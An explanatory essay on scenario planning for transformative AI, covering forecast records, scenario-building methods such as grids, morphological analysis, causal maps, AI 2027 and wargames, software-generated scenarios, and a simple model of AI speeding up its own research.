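# Scenario planning for transformative AI, and when unlikely timelines become likely

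## What is a scenario, and how does it differ from a forecast?

Scenario planning is a family of methods for making decisions when nobody can confidently predict the future. Planners describe several plausible futures and check how a proposed plan would fare in each. Military analysts and oil companies took up the approach in the mid-twentieth century. Since about 2019, researchers who study AI's long-run effects have applied it to transformative AI, meaning AI that changes the world on the scale of the industrial revolution, for instance by doubling the rate of technological progress. Informed people differ by decades on when such AI will arrive, and some doubt that it will.

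A scenario describes one possible future and the path to it. It is used to test plans and may or may not carry a probability. A forecast gives the probability of an event or a date. Convergence Analysis, an AI strategy research group, uses "AI scenario" to mean a possible pathway of AI development and deployment, including social as well as technical aspects. It can be very precise, with events for every year, or as loose as a single sentence.

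Suppose a family has to catch a morning flight and lives across a river from the airport. A forecast for the drive might be forty minutes, with a 5% chance of more than ninety. A scenario might be that a lorry overturns on the bridge, the police close it, the detour jams, and the family misses the plane. This story is plausible because each step is ordinary and follows from the one before, but it is also improbable. If the bridge closes on one morning in a hundred, and the detour jams on one closure in five, the story happens on one morning in five hundred. Adding more detail makes it easier to picture but less likely. The family would be wrong to expect it to happen, but thinking it through may still help them, because they learn that every route they know crosses the same bridge, which they could not have learned from the forecast.

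In writing about AI, a timeline is the date at which AI reaches some stated threshold, or a probability distribution over such dates. A fringe timeline is an arrival date or course of events that a forecaster or community gives a small probability because it is very early, very late or odd. The label depends on who is forecasting, since a date that one group considers unlikely can be near the middle of another group's range.

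A forecast also depends on the threshold it uses, so two people who both say "2035" may have different events in mind. Convergence Analysis collected several definitions of transformative AI. The research institute Epoch counts AI as transformative if its wide deployment would bring a change comparable to the industrial revolution. In 2019, Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone required only the potential to cause practically irreversible change in most important aspects of life. Convergence's own definition requires AI that actually causes such change across all of society. A system could meet the first two definitions while still in a laboratory, but meet the third only years later, once people had put it to use. Artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do any intellectual task a person can, is a different kind of threshold because it is defined by capability rather than effect.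 A narrow system that ended energy scarcity would transform society without being AGI.

### Three kinds of scenario

The meaning of "scenario" is disputed. Börjeson and colleagues (2006), in *Scenario types and techniques*, sort scenarios by the question a user wants answered. Predictive scenarios address what will happen, explorative scenarios what can happen, and normative scenarios how someone can reach a chosen target. Each kind has two types, named on the online reference page *scenario methods*.

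The predictive types are forecasts and what-if scenarios. A probability distribution over arrival dates for transformative AI is a forecast. A model of how quickly AI would improve once it did its own research is closer to a what-if scenario, because the date it produces depends on an assumption about research.

Explorative scenarios are either external, about events outside the planner's control, or strategic, about what might follow from the planner's own choices. Most AI scenario work is explorative. This includes combining strategic parameters, the uncertain features of the world that determine which plans work, and searching for robust strategies, which do acceptably well in many futures but may not be the best in any. *Anticipating Impacts* (Kieslich, Diakopoulos and Helberger, 2023), which asked 119 people to write short stories about generative AI and the news, used the explorative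 kind because scenario-writing aims for plausibility rather than prediction.

Normative scenarios start from a target. They are called preserving if adjusting the present system is enough to reach the target, and transforming if the system itself has to change. The standard normative method is backcasting, which works backwards from a desired future to the steps that lead there. Its AI counterpart is the theory of victory, a description of how the world avoids an AI catastrophe.

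The boundaries between the types are not strict, and Börjeson and colleagues accept that one study may contain several. They also admit that some of the people who developed the method would have disliked their decision to count forecasts as scenarios. Writers on AI strategy mostly keep the two apart and treat scenario planning as a complement to forecasting. That convention is more useful for identifying what each can do that the other can't.

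### From RAND to AI

Scenario planning grew out of Cold War strategy. Gruetzemacher and Paradice (2019), in *Alternative Techniques for Mapping Paths to HLAI*, date it to the 1960s at the RAND Corporation, an American research institute with close ties to the air force. It is most often associated with Herman Kahn, a RAND strategist who wrote out step by step how a nuclear war might begin and what might come after. Kahn later wrote *The Year 2000* with Anthony Wiener, subtitled "A Framework for Speculation on the Next Thirty-Three Years". According to Börjeson and colleagues, these early developers of scenario planning would have rejected the use of "scenario" for a prediction.

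In the early 1970s, Pierre Wack applied the technique to the oil market at Royal Dutch Shell. His team's best-known scenarios described a steep price rise forced by the producing countries, and the oil shock of 1973 established the method's reputation. Gruetzemacher and Paradice attribute its spread through industry to Shell's sustained success with it. That success is weaker evidence for the method than it sounds, because someone who describes several different futures has a fair chance of describing one that resembles what happens. The test of the method is whether the scenarios improved the company's decisions.

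Gruetzemacher and Paradice were among the first to call for scenario methods in AI. They criticised a 2009 workshop at which 13 experts had tried to draw a roadmap to human-level AI. The experts tended to favour roadmaps that matched their own research, and the workshop ended with a loose set of milestones. Gruetzemacher and Paradice proposed instead to map many scenarios as a network with causal links between them, hoping to expose paths and blind spots that no single expert would think of.

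Economists came next. Korinek (2023), in *Scenario Planning for an A(G)I Future*, offered policymakers three scenarios:

- **Business as usual.** AI raises productivity and automates a range of cognitive tasks, and the workers it displaces move into new jobs that are on average more productive.
- **AGI in 20 years**, which Korinek called the baseline. AI advances gradually until it can perform all human work tasks.
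- **AGI in five years.** The same thing happens on a compressed schedule.

The first scenario assumes that the human brain can handle tasks of unlimited complexity, so workers can always move to harder ones, as they have since the industrial revolution. The other two assume a limit, which machines eventually reach. Korinek ran the scenarios through an economic model built with Donghyun Suh. Wages rose at first in all three. In the two AGI scenarios, they then collapsed as the economy approached AGI, while output grew much faster than before. Both happened because plentiful machines replaced scarce labour. Korinek warned against reading the curves as precise predictions, since regulation, chip shortages or a public preference for human judges and priests could slow or blunt the change.

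He did attach minimum probabilities to the scenarios, giving each a better than 10% chance, which leaves up to 70 percentage points unassigned. Those minimums were enough for his argument, which he borrowed from portfolio theory. Because experts were so divided, he argued, governments should test their tax systems and safety nets against all three scenarios, watch indicators such as benchmark scores, investment and adoption, and revise the probabilities as evidence came in. JVI's *Labor Market Challenges in the Age of AI* (2024), a slide deck from the Joint Vienna Institute, repeats the three scenarios and the 10% minimum but changes the timeline for the fastest to "within 3-5 years".

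In 2024 Convergence Analysis built a research programme, AI Clarity, around scenario planning. The work involved exploring possible scenarios and evaluating strategies across them. The programme gave priority to timelines of ten years or less because they would leave society the least time to prepare.

### Why AI strategists turned to scenarios

Convergence Analysis's reason, set out by Corin Katzke, was that forecasting had done badly. Grace and colleagues ran a large survey of AI researchers and warned against treating the answers as a reliable guide. The answers varied widely between respondents and shifted with the wording of the question. Professional forecasters normally start from a base rate, the frequency of an outcome among similar past events, but there are no past transitions to transformative AI to count.

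Katzke's main evidence was a tournament on the forecasting site Metaculus. The funder Open Philanthropy commissioned the questions in 2019. Metaculus' *Forecasting AI Progress* (2020) lists dates of 9 December 2020 to 1 May 2023 and $50,000 in prize money. Participants forecast benchmark results, computing power, numbers of research papers and economic indicators, from six months to more than six years ahead. In *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament* (2023), Prieto analysed the 69 of 111 questions that had clear answers by June 2023. Forecasts received a log score, with zero for spreading probability evenly over the whole permitted range. The site's combined forecast averaged 0.701, compared with 2.17 for all resolved questions of the same type on Metaculus. About 70% of the forecasts scored above zero. Prieto concluded that Metaculus "narrowly beats chance".

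Forecasters tended to underestimate progress on benchmarks and overestimate growth in computing power and in the number of papers. Prieto interpreted this cautiously because some of the questions had little to do with AI progress, such as one about a ranking of supercomputers that mostly run numerical simulations. Forecasters did better in an earlier, smaller series from late 2019 and early 2020, in which a mix of top Metaculus forecasters and AI safety experts averaged 1.766 on the 11 comparable questions. Metaculus also reviewed 152 of its resolved AI questions and found performance significantly better than chance, though below the site's average. On yes-or-no questions, Convergence Analysis reports a Brier score (the average squared error of the probabilities) of 0.207, where always answering 50% would score 0.25 and perfect forecasts would score 0.

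From June to October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament to learn whether people with opposing views on threats to humanity, such as AI, pandemics and nuclear war, could change one another's minds. Bridget Williams and the institute report that 80 experts and 89 "superforecasters", people with a record of accurate short-range prediction, took part. Participants worked through four stages, first alone and later in teams, and the institute rewarded persuasive arguments as well as accuracy.

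According to the Forecasting Research Institute, the median superforecaster put the chance of human extinction from AI by 2100 at 0.38%, and the median AI expert put it at 3%. For an AI-caused catastrophe that kills at least a tenth of humanity, the figures were 2.13% and 12%. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that four months of discussion did not materially shift either side. They find this puzzling if the participants were weighing evidence methodically, but less so if they were looking for confirmation on questions too distant for events to prove them wrong soon. The second explanation fits the finding that the strongest believers in AI risk made extreme forecasts for the long run but not for the short run. The institute later ran a smaller exercise with 22 people, recruited because they disagreed about AI. The concerned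 group put the chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 at 20%, and the sceptical group put it at 0.12%.

Accuracy on nearer events has so far not settled this dispute. By 2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions could be scored. Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* found that experts and superforecasters had been about equally accurate overall, and that accuracy on short-run questions was unrelated to views on long-run risk. Both groups had underestimated AI progress. AI systems reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025, which superforecasters had given a 2.3% chance and experts 8.6%.

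This is a good argument against relying entirely on one forecast, but a weaker one for scenario planning, because forecasters' poor record doesn't show whether people who plan with scenarios make better decisions. Katzke does not claim that scenarios can replace forecasts. A strategy that works in every scenario would be ideal, but most will work in some and fail in others, so the planner has to judge which group of scenarios is more likely. Scenario planners disagree about whether to write that judgement down as a number.

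Small sets of scenarios also tend to leave out the ends of the range of possible futures. Traditional methods use between two and eight scenarios, according to Gruetzemacher and Paradice. Korinek's fastest path took five years, and he had no scenario in which AGI arrives after half a century. *Global Economic and Financial Implications of Artificial Intelligence* (Barhoumi, de Carvalho and colleagues, 2026) describes an IMF exercise with two five-year scenarios, one with slow and uneven adoption of AI and one with runaway adoption. Both assume rapid progress in what AI can do, so the exercise doesn't cover a stall in the technology. These omissions matter little when most of the probability lies in the middle, but with AI it may not. If AI systems speed up the research that produces them, a small change in assumptions can move the arrival date from decades away to a few years, and the extremes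 may then hold much of the probability.

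## How are scenarios of AI's future built?

There are always far more possible futures than anyone can study, so planners discard most of them. The method they choose largely determines which ones they leave out, and so what happens to the unlikely ones. AI strategists have used four main methods on paper. They combine a few strategic parameters in a grid, filter a much larger number of combinations, draw maps of causes, or write a single detailed story. They also run games with human players, and some researchers now leave part of the work to software.

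### Grids of strategic parameters

The simplest method varies one strategic parameter across a few values. Korinek's three scenarios vary the arrival date of AGI. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, varied the difficulty of making AI safe and described what its research would achieve in optimistic, intermediate and pessimistic cases. Its safety techniques would help train beneficial systems in the optimistic case, but in the pessimistic case they would fail, and Anthropic could use the failure as evidence that the problem has no solution.

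Many planners cross two parameters, taking two extremes of each to make a two-by-two grid of four scenarios. Convergence Analysis crossed Korinek's three dates with Anthropic's three levels of safety difficulty to get nine. Crossing parameters is useful because the better value of one can depend on the other. If safety turns out to be easy, for example, AGI might do more good than harm, and AGI in five years could then be better than AGI in 20, even though the later date looks better when considered alone.

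The planner also has to choose which strategic parameters to use as axes. Some are fixed features of the world, such as how closely general intelligence is tied to the pursuit of goals. Others are policies that somebody could change, such as whether international safety standards exist. Whether a parameter is under the planner's control can depend on who the planner is. A start-up has to take export controls on chips as given, but the government that writes them can change them.

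A grid gives every combination the same amount of space, however unlikely it is. Suppose a planner thinks there is a 10% chance of AGI within five years and a 20% chance that safety is very hard, and treats the two as independent. The cell that combines them has a 2% chance of coming true but takes up a ninth of the grid. This can keep the planner from forgetting about that future, but it can also mislead readers into thinking the nine cells are equally likely. The grid omits any values that nobody put on an axis, such as the very early and very late dates missing from Korinek's three.

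Grids also grow quickly, because the number of cells is the product of the numbers of values. Hua and Belfield ran into this when they studied whether the European Union could still enforce its competition law under different paths of AI development. They used five variables:

- which input matters most for progress (algorithms, computing power or data);
- the speed of development;
- the capability of the systems;
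- the number of leading actors;
- whether those actors are companies or states, and whether they compete or cooperate.

The first four have three values each and the last has six, which makes 3 × 3 × 3 × 3 × 6 = 486 combinations. Convergence Analysis puts the limit for reasoning through every combination at around four to six parameters, depending on how many values each can take. Hua and Belfield avoided this problem by assessing the law against one variable at a time, which takes 18 judgements instead of 486, but they could not see effects that appear only when variables combine. For example, a regulator might cope with either very fast development or a single dominant developer, but fail when it faces both.

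### Morphological analysis

Morphological analysis starts from a long list of parameters and uses logic to cut down the combinations. The planner writes out the possible values of each parameter, compares the values two at a time, and strikes out pairs that cannot occur together, along with every full combination that contains one of those pairs. Working with pairs saves a great deal of work. Nine yes-or-no parameters give 512 combinations but only 144 pairs of values, and striking out a single pair removes 128 combinations. The planner then sorts the remaining combinations into a few groups and writes a story for each group.

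The largest exercise of this kind in AI strategy is *Examining The Differential Risk from High-Level Artificial Intelligence* (2022), by Kilian, Ventura and Bailey of the National Intelligence University in the United States. They listed 14 parameters, from the capability of AI systems to the strength of international governance, and counted 47 possible values across them. Multiplying together the number of values for each parameter gives their total of 15,116,544 combinations, although those numbers add up to 46.

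To reduce them, Kilian and colleagues surveyed AI researchers, risk analysts and people from AI safety forums. Respondents rated each value separately for how likely it was and how much it would affect international security. The researchers received 79 sets of ratings for likelihood and 42 for impact, a gap they attribute to the impact questions being more speculative. They then paired the values and averaged their scores. For example, AGI scored 0.51 for likelihood and a competitive takeoff scored 0.55, so the pair scored 0.53. Once they had removed redundant and inconsistent pairs, 1,120 remained. A clustering algorithm called k-means sorted these into groups with similar scores. The user of k-means has to say how many groups to make, and they settled on four:

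- **Balancing Act.** Countries turn inward after the pandemic, and advanced AI arrives only after about 2062.
- **Accelerating Change.** Technology giants and rival blocs drive AI forward faster than institutions can manage, with advanced AI arriving between 2042 and 2062.
- **Shadow Intelligent Networks.** General abilities emerge from a network of many limited systems that communicate with one another, over the same period.
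- **Emergence.** A fast takeoff happens before 2042 in an Asian country, during an arms race.

Nobody scored the full combinations, which makes the drop from 15 million of them to four scenarios less impressive. The survey scored single values, and the algorithm averaged those scores in pairs. An average can't show whether two things are likely to happen together. If two independent events each have about an even chance, both will happen about a quarter of the time, but the average of their probabilities is still about a half. The scores also weren't true probabilities. Those for the three arrival windows (under 20 years, 20 to 40, and over 40) add up to 1.51, but the probabilities of mutually exclusive outcomes can't add up to more than 1.

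Similar scores also provide little evidence about cause. In Emergence, the fast takeoff happens in Asia, although respondents thought advanced AI was most likely to appear in the United States or Europe. Kilian and colleagues note a similarly unusual combination in Accelerating Change, which has good safety standards despite a hostile geopolitical climate. They count such combinations as a benefit because other scenario writers rarely include them. But the arithmetic produced these combinations, and nobody had first argued that they made sense.

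Convergence Analysis objects that scenarios built from expert forecasts can be no better at prediction than the forecasts. The method therefore tends to drop futures the experts think unlikely, which is a problem because scenario planning is meant to make up for weak forecasting. Some unlikely futures do survive. Emergence was rated "somewhat unlikely" overall, but it stayed in the set because respondents also rated impact, and its impact rating was the highest. The unlikely futures that were dropped were mostly mixtures of features. Advanced AI arrives before 2042 in only one of the four scenarios, along with a fast takeoff, an arms race and tight central control, so somebody who expects AI to arrive early but spread gradually has no scenario to plan with. Experts in the Forecasting Research Institute's tournament that same year were underestimating AI progress, so early arrival needed more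 coverage.

The Centre for Future Generations (CFG), a European think tank, built a set of scenarios for policymakers, *Advanced AI Possible Futures*, between August 2024 and April 2025. It used morphological analysis and judgement rather than a survey. Its researchers started with 25 parameters that could change major decisions, then cut them to nine by removing those that mainly act through others or follow from them. They turned each of the nine into a yes-or-no question with a threshold. For instance, AI research counts as automated if AI agents can speed up the whole research process at least threefold, and a developer counts as a clear front-runner if it is at least a year ahead of its competitors.

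The researchers then discarded combinations they considered inconsistent, implausible or irrelevant, and these three reasons affect unlikely futures very differently. Their example of an inconsistency is a world with a clear front-runner and a narrow American lead over China but no international agreement. This is a contradiction if the front-runner is American, because an American firm can't be a year ahead of everyone and less than a year ahead of China. But a Chinese developer a year ahead of everyone would satisfy both definitions as CFG wrote them. Taken literally, the rule also removes that future, which is improbable but not impossible.

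Implausibility is more openly a matter of opinion. CFG ruled out an arms race between the United States and China without automated AI research because it judged that governments would probably not treat AI as a security priority until it was producing rapid gains. That judgement removed a quarter of the 512 combinations. But a government might start a huge programme because it expects automated research and wants to achieve it first.

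Researchers can leave out likely futures because they are less relevant to their purpose. The researchers here excluded the possibility that anyone can download powerful AI models and no large-scale misuse follows. They say they left it out because misuse matters more to policymakers and because they wanted a manageable number of scenarios, "not because it is unlikely." When they earlier cut their parameters from 25 to nine, they also dropped some stranger events. One was a takeoff in which a developer goes from half-automated research to superintelligence in less than a month, which they thought mainly affected the risk of losing control of AI. Another was a Chinese move against Taiwan, though an invasion of Taiwan later appeared in one of the stories.

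This process produced about ten narratives, grouped into five families with different endings inside them: Plateau, Big AI, Diplomacy, Arms Race and Take-off. In one Plateau ending, a large training run in 2027 gives disappointing results and progress stalls the next year. The IMF's two scenarios leave out this kind of technical stall. Twenty outside experts with no direct ties to industry commented on the drafts, and their comments widened the set. The first draft assumed that an arms race would end in open conflict, but some feedback suggested a long standoff between cautious rivals, and CFG kept both endings. CFG considered attaching likelihoods to the scenarios but decided against it.

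### Causal maps

Filtering produces a list of end states but shows little about how one parameter affects another. To show this, a planner can draw a causal map, in which each parameter is a point and each influence is an arrow. The arrows lead from today's uncertainties to an outcome such as catastrophe. Gruetzemacher and Paradice proposed something similar, mapping AI scenarios as a network. The best-known attempt is *Modeling Transformative AI Risks*, by Clarke and colleagues. Convergence Analysis describes it as having 26 main parameters that affect the probability of an existential catastrophe, directly or through each other. Each parameter has its own smaller model.

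An example with invented numbers shows how such a map works. Suppose there is a 10% chance that transformative AI arrives early. Adequate safety methods have a 20% chance of being ready in time if it does, and a 60% chance if it arrives later. The probability that the methods are not ready is then 0.1 × 0.8 + 0.9 × 0.4, or 44%. Early arrival has only a 10% chance but accounts for 8 of those 44 percentage points, or 18% of the total risk. The planner can also test a policy by changing one number. Preparation that raises the chance of readiness in the early case from 20% to 50% lowers the total risk from 44% to 41%.

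In this kind of model, an unlikely event keeps its small probability and affects the result in proportion. It doesn't fill one of nine equal cells, as it might in a grid, and planners don't have to leave it out to keep the exercise manageable. Strategies are also simple to evaluate because the model already includes the danger. With a grid or a set of clusters, the planner has to work out separately how dangerous each scenario is.

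The method's weakness is that leaving out an arrow amounts to assuming the effect is impossible. In the example, early arrival affects safety only through readiness. If it also made governments panic, the calculation would leave that out, and a reader couldn't tell from the 44% that anything was missing. Convergence Analysis calls the method fragile for this reason. Whoever draws the map has to get a great deal right in advance about a transition that has no precedent. Safety engineers have had similar trouble with accidents in complex systems, and many now study how a whole system behaves instead of tracing chains of cause and effect. A causal map is most useful for showing where two people disagree, since they can compare their numbers for the same arrow. The final probability it produces is much less reliable.

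### A single detailed story

Another approach is to describe one future in detail instead of covering a range of them. The author starts from the present and writes forward one period at a time, choosing what would most plausibly happen next. The best-known example is *AI 2027*, which the forecasters Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland published with three co-authors in April 2025. *AI 2027* describes AI companies automating their own research and soon afterwards building systems far more capable than people. The authors wrote until they reached an ending, then scrapped the draft and started again. They later added a second, more hopeful ending that branches off from the same story.

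Writing forward makes an author explain more than filling in a grid does. A grid cell may only need the label "fast takeoff, arms race", but an author writing a story that passes through the same situation has to explain where the chips and electricity come from, who knows what is happening, and why nobody stops it. If the author can't find a believable way from one period to the next, that suggests the combination isn't coherent. CFG also drafted its scenarios year by year. Stories that began alike shared the same text until an event separated them, which made the turning points easy to see.

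Many readers took the year in the title as the date when the authors expected AGI. Kokotajlo and Lifland explain in a footnote that the authors disagreed somewhat about dates, and that their median was later than the date in the story, which shows "something like our mode", or roughly the single most likely date. The two can be years apart. Suppose a forecaster gives AGI an 18% chance of arriving in 2027, 14% in 2028, 11% in 2029 and 9% in 2030, and spreads the rest over later years. The most likely year is 2027, but there is an 82% chance that AGI doesn't arrive that year. The median is 2030, when the cumulative probability first passes 50%. A story has to use some year, and the median is no better a choice than the mode, since in this example 2030 is only half as likely as 2027.

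Whether AGI arrives in 2027 would therefore be a poor test of the forecasts, because a forecaster who gave that year 18% would not be very surprised by either outcome. The scenario's intermediate claims about what AI can do and how companies and governments respond are a better test, because they have dates and anyone can check many of them well before the ending is due.

Kokotajlo had already written one such story. In 2021, the year before ChatGPT came out, he published "What 2026 Looks Like", which described the following years one by one. Kokotajlo and Lifland say that it got many things right, and list:

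- the rise of chatbots;
- chain of thought, where a model writes out intermediate steps before it answers;
- inference scaling, which means using more computing power when a model answers as well as when it learns;
- sweeping export controls on AI chips;
- training runs that cost $100 million.

This record is more impressive than Shell's in one respect, since Kokotajlo wrote only one scenario. But the authors chose the list themselves, and it contains no misses. A long scenario contains many claims, so five successes don't give a hit rate without a count of the failures. The successes do show that someone who thought carefully about the effects of more computing power could anticipate specific developments, including a political one, several years ahead.

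A single story leaves less room for unlikely events than any of the other methods, because the author follows only one branch at each step. An author who always picks the most likely branch will write a future without surprises, which is itself improbable. If the most likely branch has an 80% chance at each of ten steps, the chance that events follow the whole story is about 11%. Writers can add a surprise deliberately, but they have to choose which one, and only from those they have thought of.

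### Games with human players

One way around this is a scenario game, in which different people play governments and companies and their decisions create the story, so no single person decides what everybody does. *Intelligence Rising* is a tabletop game about a race to build radically transformative AI, which its designers define as AI that changes society as much as farming or the steam engine did. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) draws lessons from 43 games, played over almost 200 hours between September 2020 and July 2024.

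Two of the four teams play the governments of the United States and China, and the other two play technology companies such as Alphabet or Tencent. Each turn represents about two years. In a turn, a team chooses up to two policy actions of any kind and divides its research effort among the available technologies. Teams commit to their choices before they learn what the others have done, and they may keep an action secret. The facilitator then decides what happens, often with dice. Teams have budgets and scores for military strength, cyber power and influence. When a team deploys radically transformative AI, another dice roll determines whether it is safe.

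Three facilitators separately wrote down the patterns they had noticed, then compared them. Espionage was widespread. Companies raced one another whenever research was public, and told governments that safety was important while often neglecting it themselves. Several teams frequently reached the most advanced AI on the last turn, so there was rarely one winner. In quite a few games, the side that was behind attacked the leader to stop it. Treaties to slow AI development or pursue it jointly were rare and fragile. After the teams signed one, the facilitator privately asked each team whether it would comply, and usually at least one with a large research capacity did not.

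Gruetzemacher and colleagues report that no team delayed deployment because of imminent safety concerns, even though in almost every game the facilitator explicitly offered the deploying team the chance to wait. Many players already knew about those concerns, and in at least ten games more than half of the players worked in AI development or governance.

A lone author could have invented any of these events but might have left them out. An author knows everything that happens in the story and tends to give the characters sensible strategies, while players see only part of the situation and have little time. Some government teams were still working on misinformation and data rules when companies were close to radically transformative AI. Players representing China and a Chinese company often sat at the same table and planned together, although the facilitators had introduced them as separate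 teams. American companies signed agreements and then secretly continued the forbidden research. Foolish, loyal or dishonest behavior of this kind is hard to write convincingly because it looks like a plot device in a story.

Repeating a game also makes unlikely events more likely to appear. An event with a 2% chance of happening in any one game has a 58% chance of happening at least once in 43 games. Nuclear weapons, for example, were used in a few games. A series of games is therefore a good way to discover possible events but a poor way to measure their probability, since how often an event occurs depends on the game's players and rules.

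Gruetzemacher and colleagues say they designed *Intelligence Rising* so that companies race ahead and create problems unless governments act early. The finding that governments are slow to respond is partly a result of that design. The three facilitators helped create the game, judged the players' actions and co-wrote the study. They filled in record forms for only 17 of the 43 games, and mostly recruited groups by word of mouth among people interested in AI risk. The refusal to delay is harder to attribute to the design, because players always had that option. Even so, people are bolder in a game that is about to end than when they have to live with the consequences.

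Players of *Intelligence Rising* create their own crisis, whereas RAND's researchers give the players of their Day After AGI exercises a crisis and study how they respond. According to RAND, the participants act as a committee of the National Security Council, the senior officials who advise the American president. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) reports on six runs of an exercise called Two Moonshots, which has two turns. In the first, intelligence agencies report that the Chinese Communist Party plans to spend $200 billion to achieve AGI within 12 months. In the second, a leading American company says it has crossed a threshold that amounts to AGI and asks the government for direct support.

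The participants first had to decide whether to believe either claim. They disagreed about what was holding American companies back, and often favoured investment and looser energy regulation. They also considered giving companies access to sensitive or even classified data. They disagreed mainly about what AGI would mean for the country that got it first. Those who expected a lasting advantage wanted an aggressive response, fast enough that the government would have to bypass its normal procedures. Those who worried more about falling behind China than about threats to humanity wanted to speed up American work or obstruct China's, while those more concerned with safety were willing to give up some of the American lead in return for an understanding with China.

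So the same facts led to opposite recommendations, depending on the players' prior beliefs. This is usually hard to see in a written scenario, because the author's beliefs decide what the characters do. Predd and colleagues also report that players' recommendations to the president depended on how much time they thought there was, which in turn depended on how they defined AGI.

An exercise of this type can start from any event, however improbable, because the players have to accept it. In Two Moonshots, a government spends enormous sums before AGI exists, whereas CFG assumed that such an intense rivalry would begin only after AI was speeding up research. *Infinite Potential* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026) describes another exercise in the series, run ten times with 119 participants, that begins with the accidental release of a virus designed by AI. RAND's Rich Girven counts 52 two-hour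 sessions over about a year, using nine different crises. Designers chose those crises, so the series covers an unlikely event only if a designer thought of it. Players add unexpected reactions, but only within a two-hour session.

### Scenarios made by software

Software can generate possible futures much faster than a workshop can, and can do it again whenever the facts change. The newest work on this uses automated planners, which search by logical rules for sequences of actions, and language models, which write text.

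Abdelwahed, Espasa and Meneguzzi (2026) built *Polyscene*, an automated planner for scenarios. They objected that workshops typically produce only three to five scenarios, are open to the biases of the experts in the room, and take too much effort to repeat. An analyst first writes a formal model of the subject. The model lists the actors and their aims, the facts that can change, and the possible events, with the conditions each event requires and the changes it causes. The analyst also chooses the drivers, which are the facts that distinguish one future from another, and sets a maximum number of events.

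Shell's oil scenarios are a small example. The drivers are whether the cartel of oil producers stays united and whether there is a war in the Middle East. With at most three events, Polyscene finds two scenarios. In one, war breaks out, the United States resupplies its ally, and the cartel imposes an embargo. In the other, the cartel splits and the importing economy grows. The program rejects a story in which the cartel imposes an embargo and then splits, because an embargo in the model requires a united cartel.

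Polyscene accepts a sequence only if it passes several tests. Each action must serve the actor's interests, respond to another actor's action, or prepare for a later step that does one of these. The events must connect with each other. Something the organisation cares about must change, and the outcome must differ from what the organisation expects. The program then returns one story for each distinct final combination of drivers, so the analyst doesn't receive many versions of the same future.

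Abdelwahed and colleagues have applied Polyscene to wars and shipping routes, but not to AI. Their model of conflict covers China, Iran, Israel, Russia, Ukraine and the United States, which form 15 pairs of countries. It starts from the situation on 1 January 2021 and allows five events. Polyscene found eight outcomes in about eight seconds on a laptop, and five of the 15 pairs were at war in at least one of them. By 1 January 2026, three pairs had fought, counting brief exchanges of strikes, and all three were among those five: Russia and Ukraine, Iran and Israel, and Iran and the United States.

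Someone who picked five of the 15 pairs at random would include all three only about one time in 45. However, the researchers already knew about the wars when they chose the countries and wrote the rules, even though the program's starting data came from before 2021. They present the exercise as an illustration, not a test. In a second example, the scenarios for the Suez Canal included the blockage of March 2021 and the diversion of ships from the Red Sea in December 2023, but missed the factory stoppages that followed in January 2024.

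Unusually, the planner ignores probability, so a familiar future has no advantage over a strange one. An earlier system, IBM's Scenario Planning Advisor, scored each sequence by its estimated likelihood before grouping them. Polyscene's limit on the number of events is a cruder way to exclude some unlikely futures. A war between friendly countries needs more steps than a war between enemies, so a low limit excludes it. With a limit of five events, China goes to war with nobody. Raising the limit to seven increases the number of outcomes from eight to 11. Polyscene can't produce an event that is missing from the analyst's model at any limit, so it can surprise its user only with new combinations of events already in the model.

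A language model can write scenarios without a formal model of the subject, and could suggest events the analyst had never considered. But no rule stops it from describing an embargo by a cartel that has already split. Abdelwahed and colleagues say that language models produce scenarios that read smoothly but often contradict themselves, and that invented facts make the scenarios less credible. The smooth prose also makes the contradictions harder to notice.

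It is doubtful that language models widen the range of scenarios. They learn from existing writing, so when asked for a story about the future of AI, they most easily produce one that many people have already told. *Human diversity fuels collective creativity that large language models cannot simulate* (Dong and Yakura, 2026), a preprint not yet peer reviewed, argues that these models can't reproduce the creativity that a group gets from the differences between its members. If that also applies to scenarios, a hundred stories from one model could cover a narrower range than ten from people who disagree. Planners can check this with Polyscene's rule, which is to sort the stories by how they end and count the different endings instead of the stories.

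## What happens to a forecast when AI speeds up AI research?

Many forecasts extend a trend. If a factory has made 100 machine tools a year for a decade, 100 is a good guess for next year. It's no longer a good guess once the factory starts using its own tools to make more tools, because its output then depends on how many tools it has already made. The ten years of steady production provide no evidence about how strong that effect will be.

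AI has a similar record of fairly regular growth. The computing power that developers use to train leading models, for example, has grown roughly four- to sixfold a year since 2010. In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) warn that extending such trends assumes continuity and so can't predict a breakthrough or a plateau. The record also comes from a period when people did nearly all the research, and companies kept up the pace by adding people and chips. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) cite estimates that staff at leading AI companies has grown two- to threefold a year and the supply of chips more than threefold.

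If AI systems take over the research, the supply of researchers will depend on AI progress, and extending the old trend may underestimate the pace of progress. It may also overestimate that pace, because companies can't triple their staff and chips every year forever.

### Software that improves itself

The simplest model of this feedback assumes that AI does all the research and that the number of chips stays fixed. Let A be the level of AI software, so that when A doubles, the same chips can do twice as much AI work. Let R be all the research done so far. The model links them with the equation

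A = R^r

where r, the returns to research, is the number of times software doubles in efficiency for each doubling of cumulative research. Because AI does the research, the rate at which new research accumulates, dR/dt, is proportional to A.

To double A, the researchers have to multiply R by 2^(1/r), so each doubling needs 2^(1/r) times as much new research as the one before. But the software is also twice as good after each doubling, so research goes twice as fast. Each doubling therefore takes 2^(1/r)/2 = 2^((1−r)/r) times as long as the last.

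With r = 0.8, each doubling needs 2.38 times as much research as the last, from a workforce that has only doubled, so it takes 1.19 times as long. With r = 1.2, it needs 1.78 times as much research and takes 0.89 times as long. At r = 1 the two effects cancel, which makes 1 the dividing line between progress that slows down and progress that speeds up. If the first doubling takes six months, the model gives these times:

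| Returns to research (r) | Tenth doubling | Ten doublings in total | Twenty doublings in total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 29 months | 12.3 years | 82 years |
| 1.0 | 6 months | 5 years | 10 years |
| 1.2 | 2 months | 3.1 years | 4.1 years |

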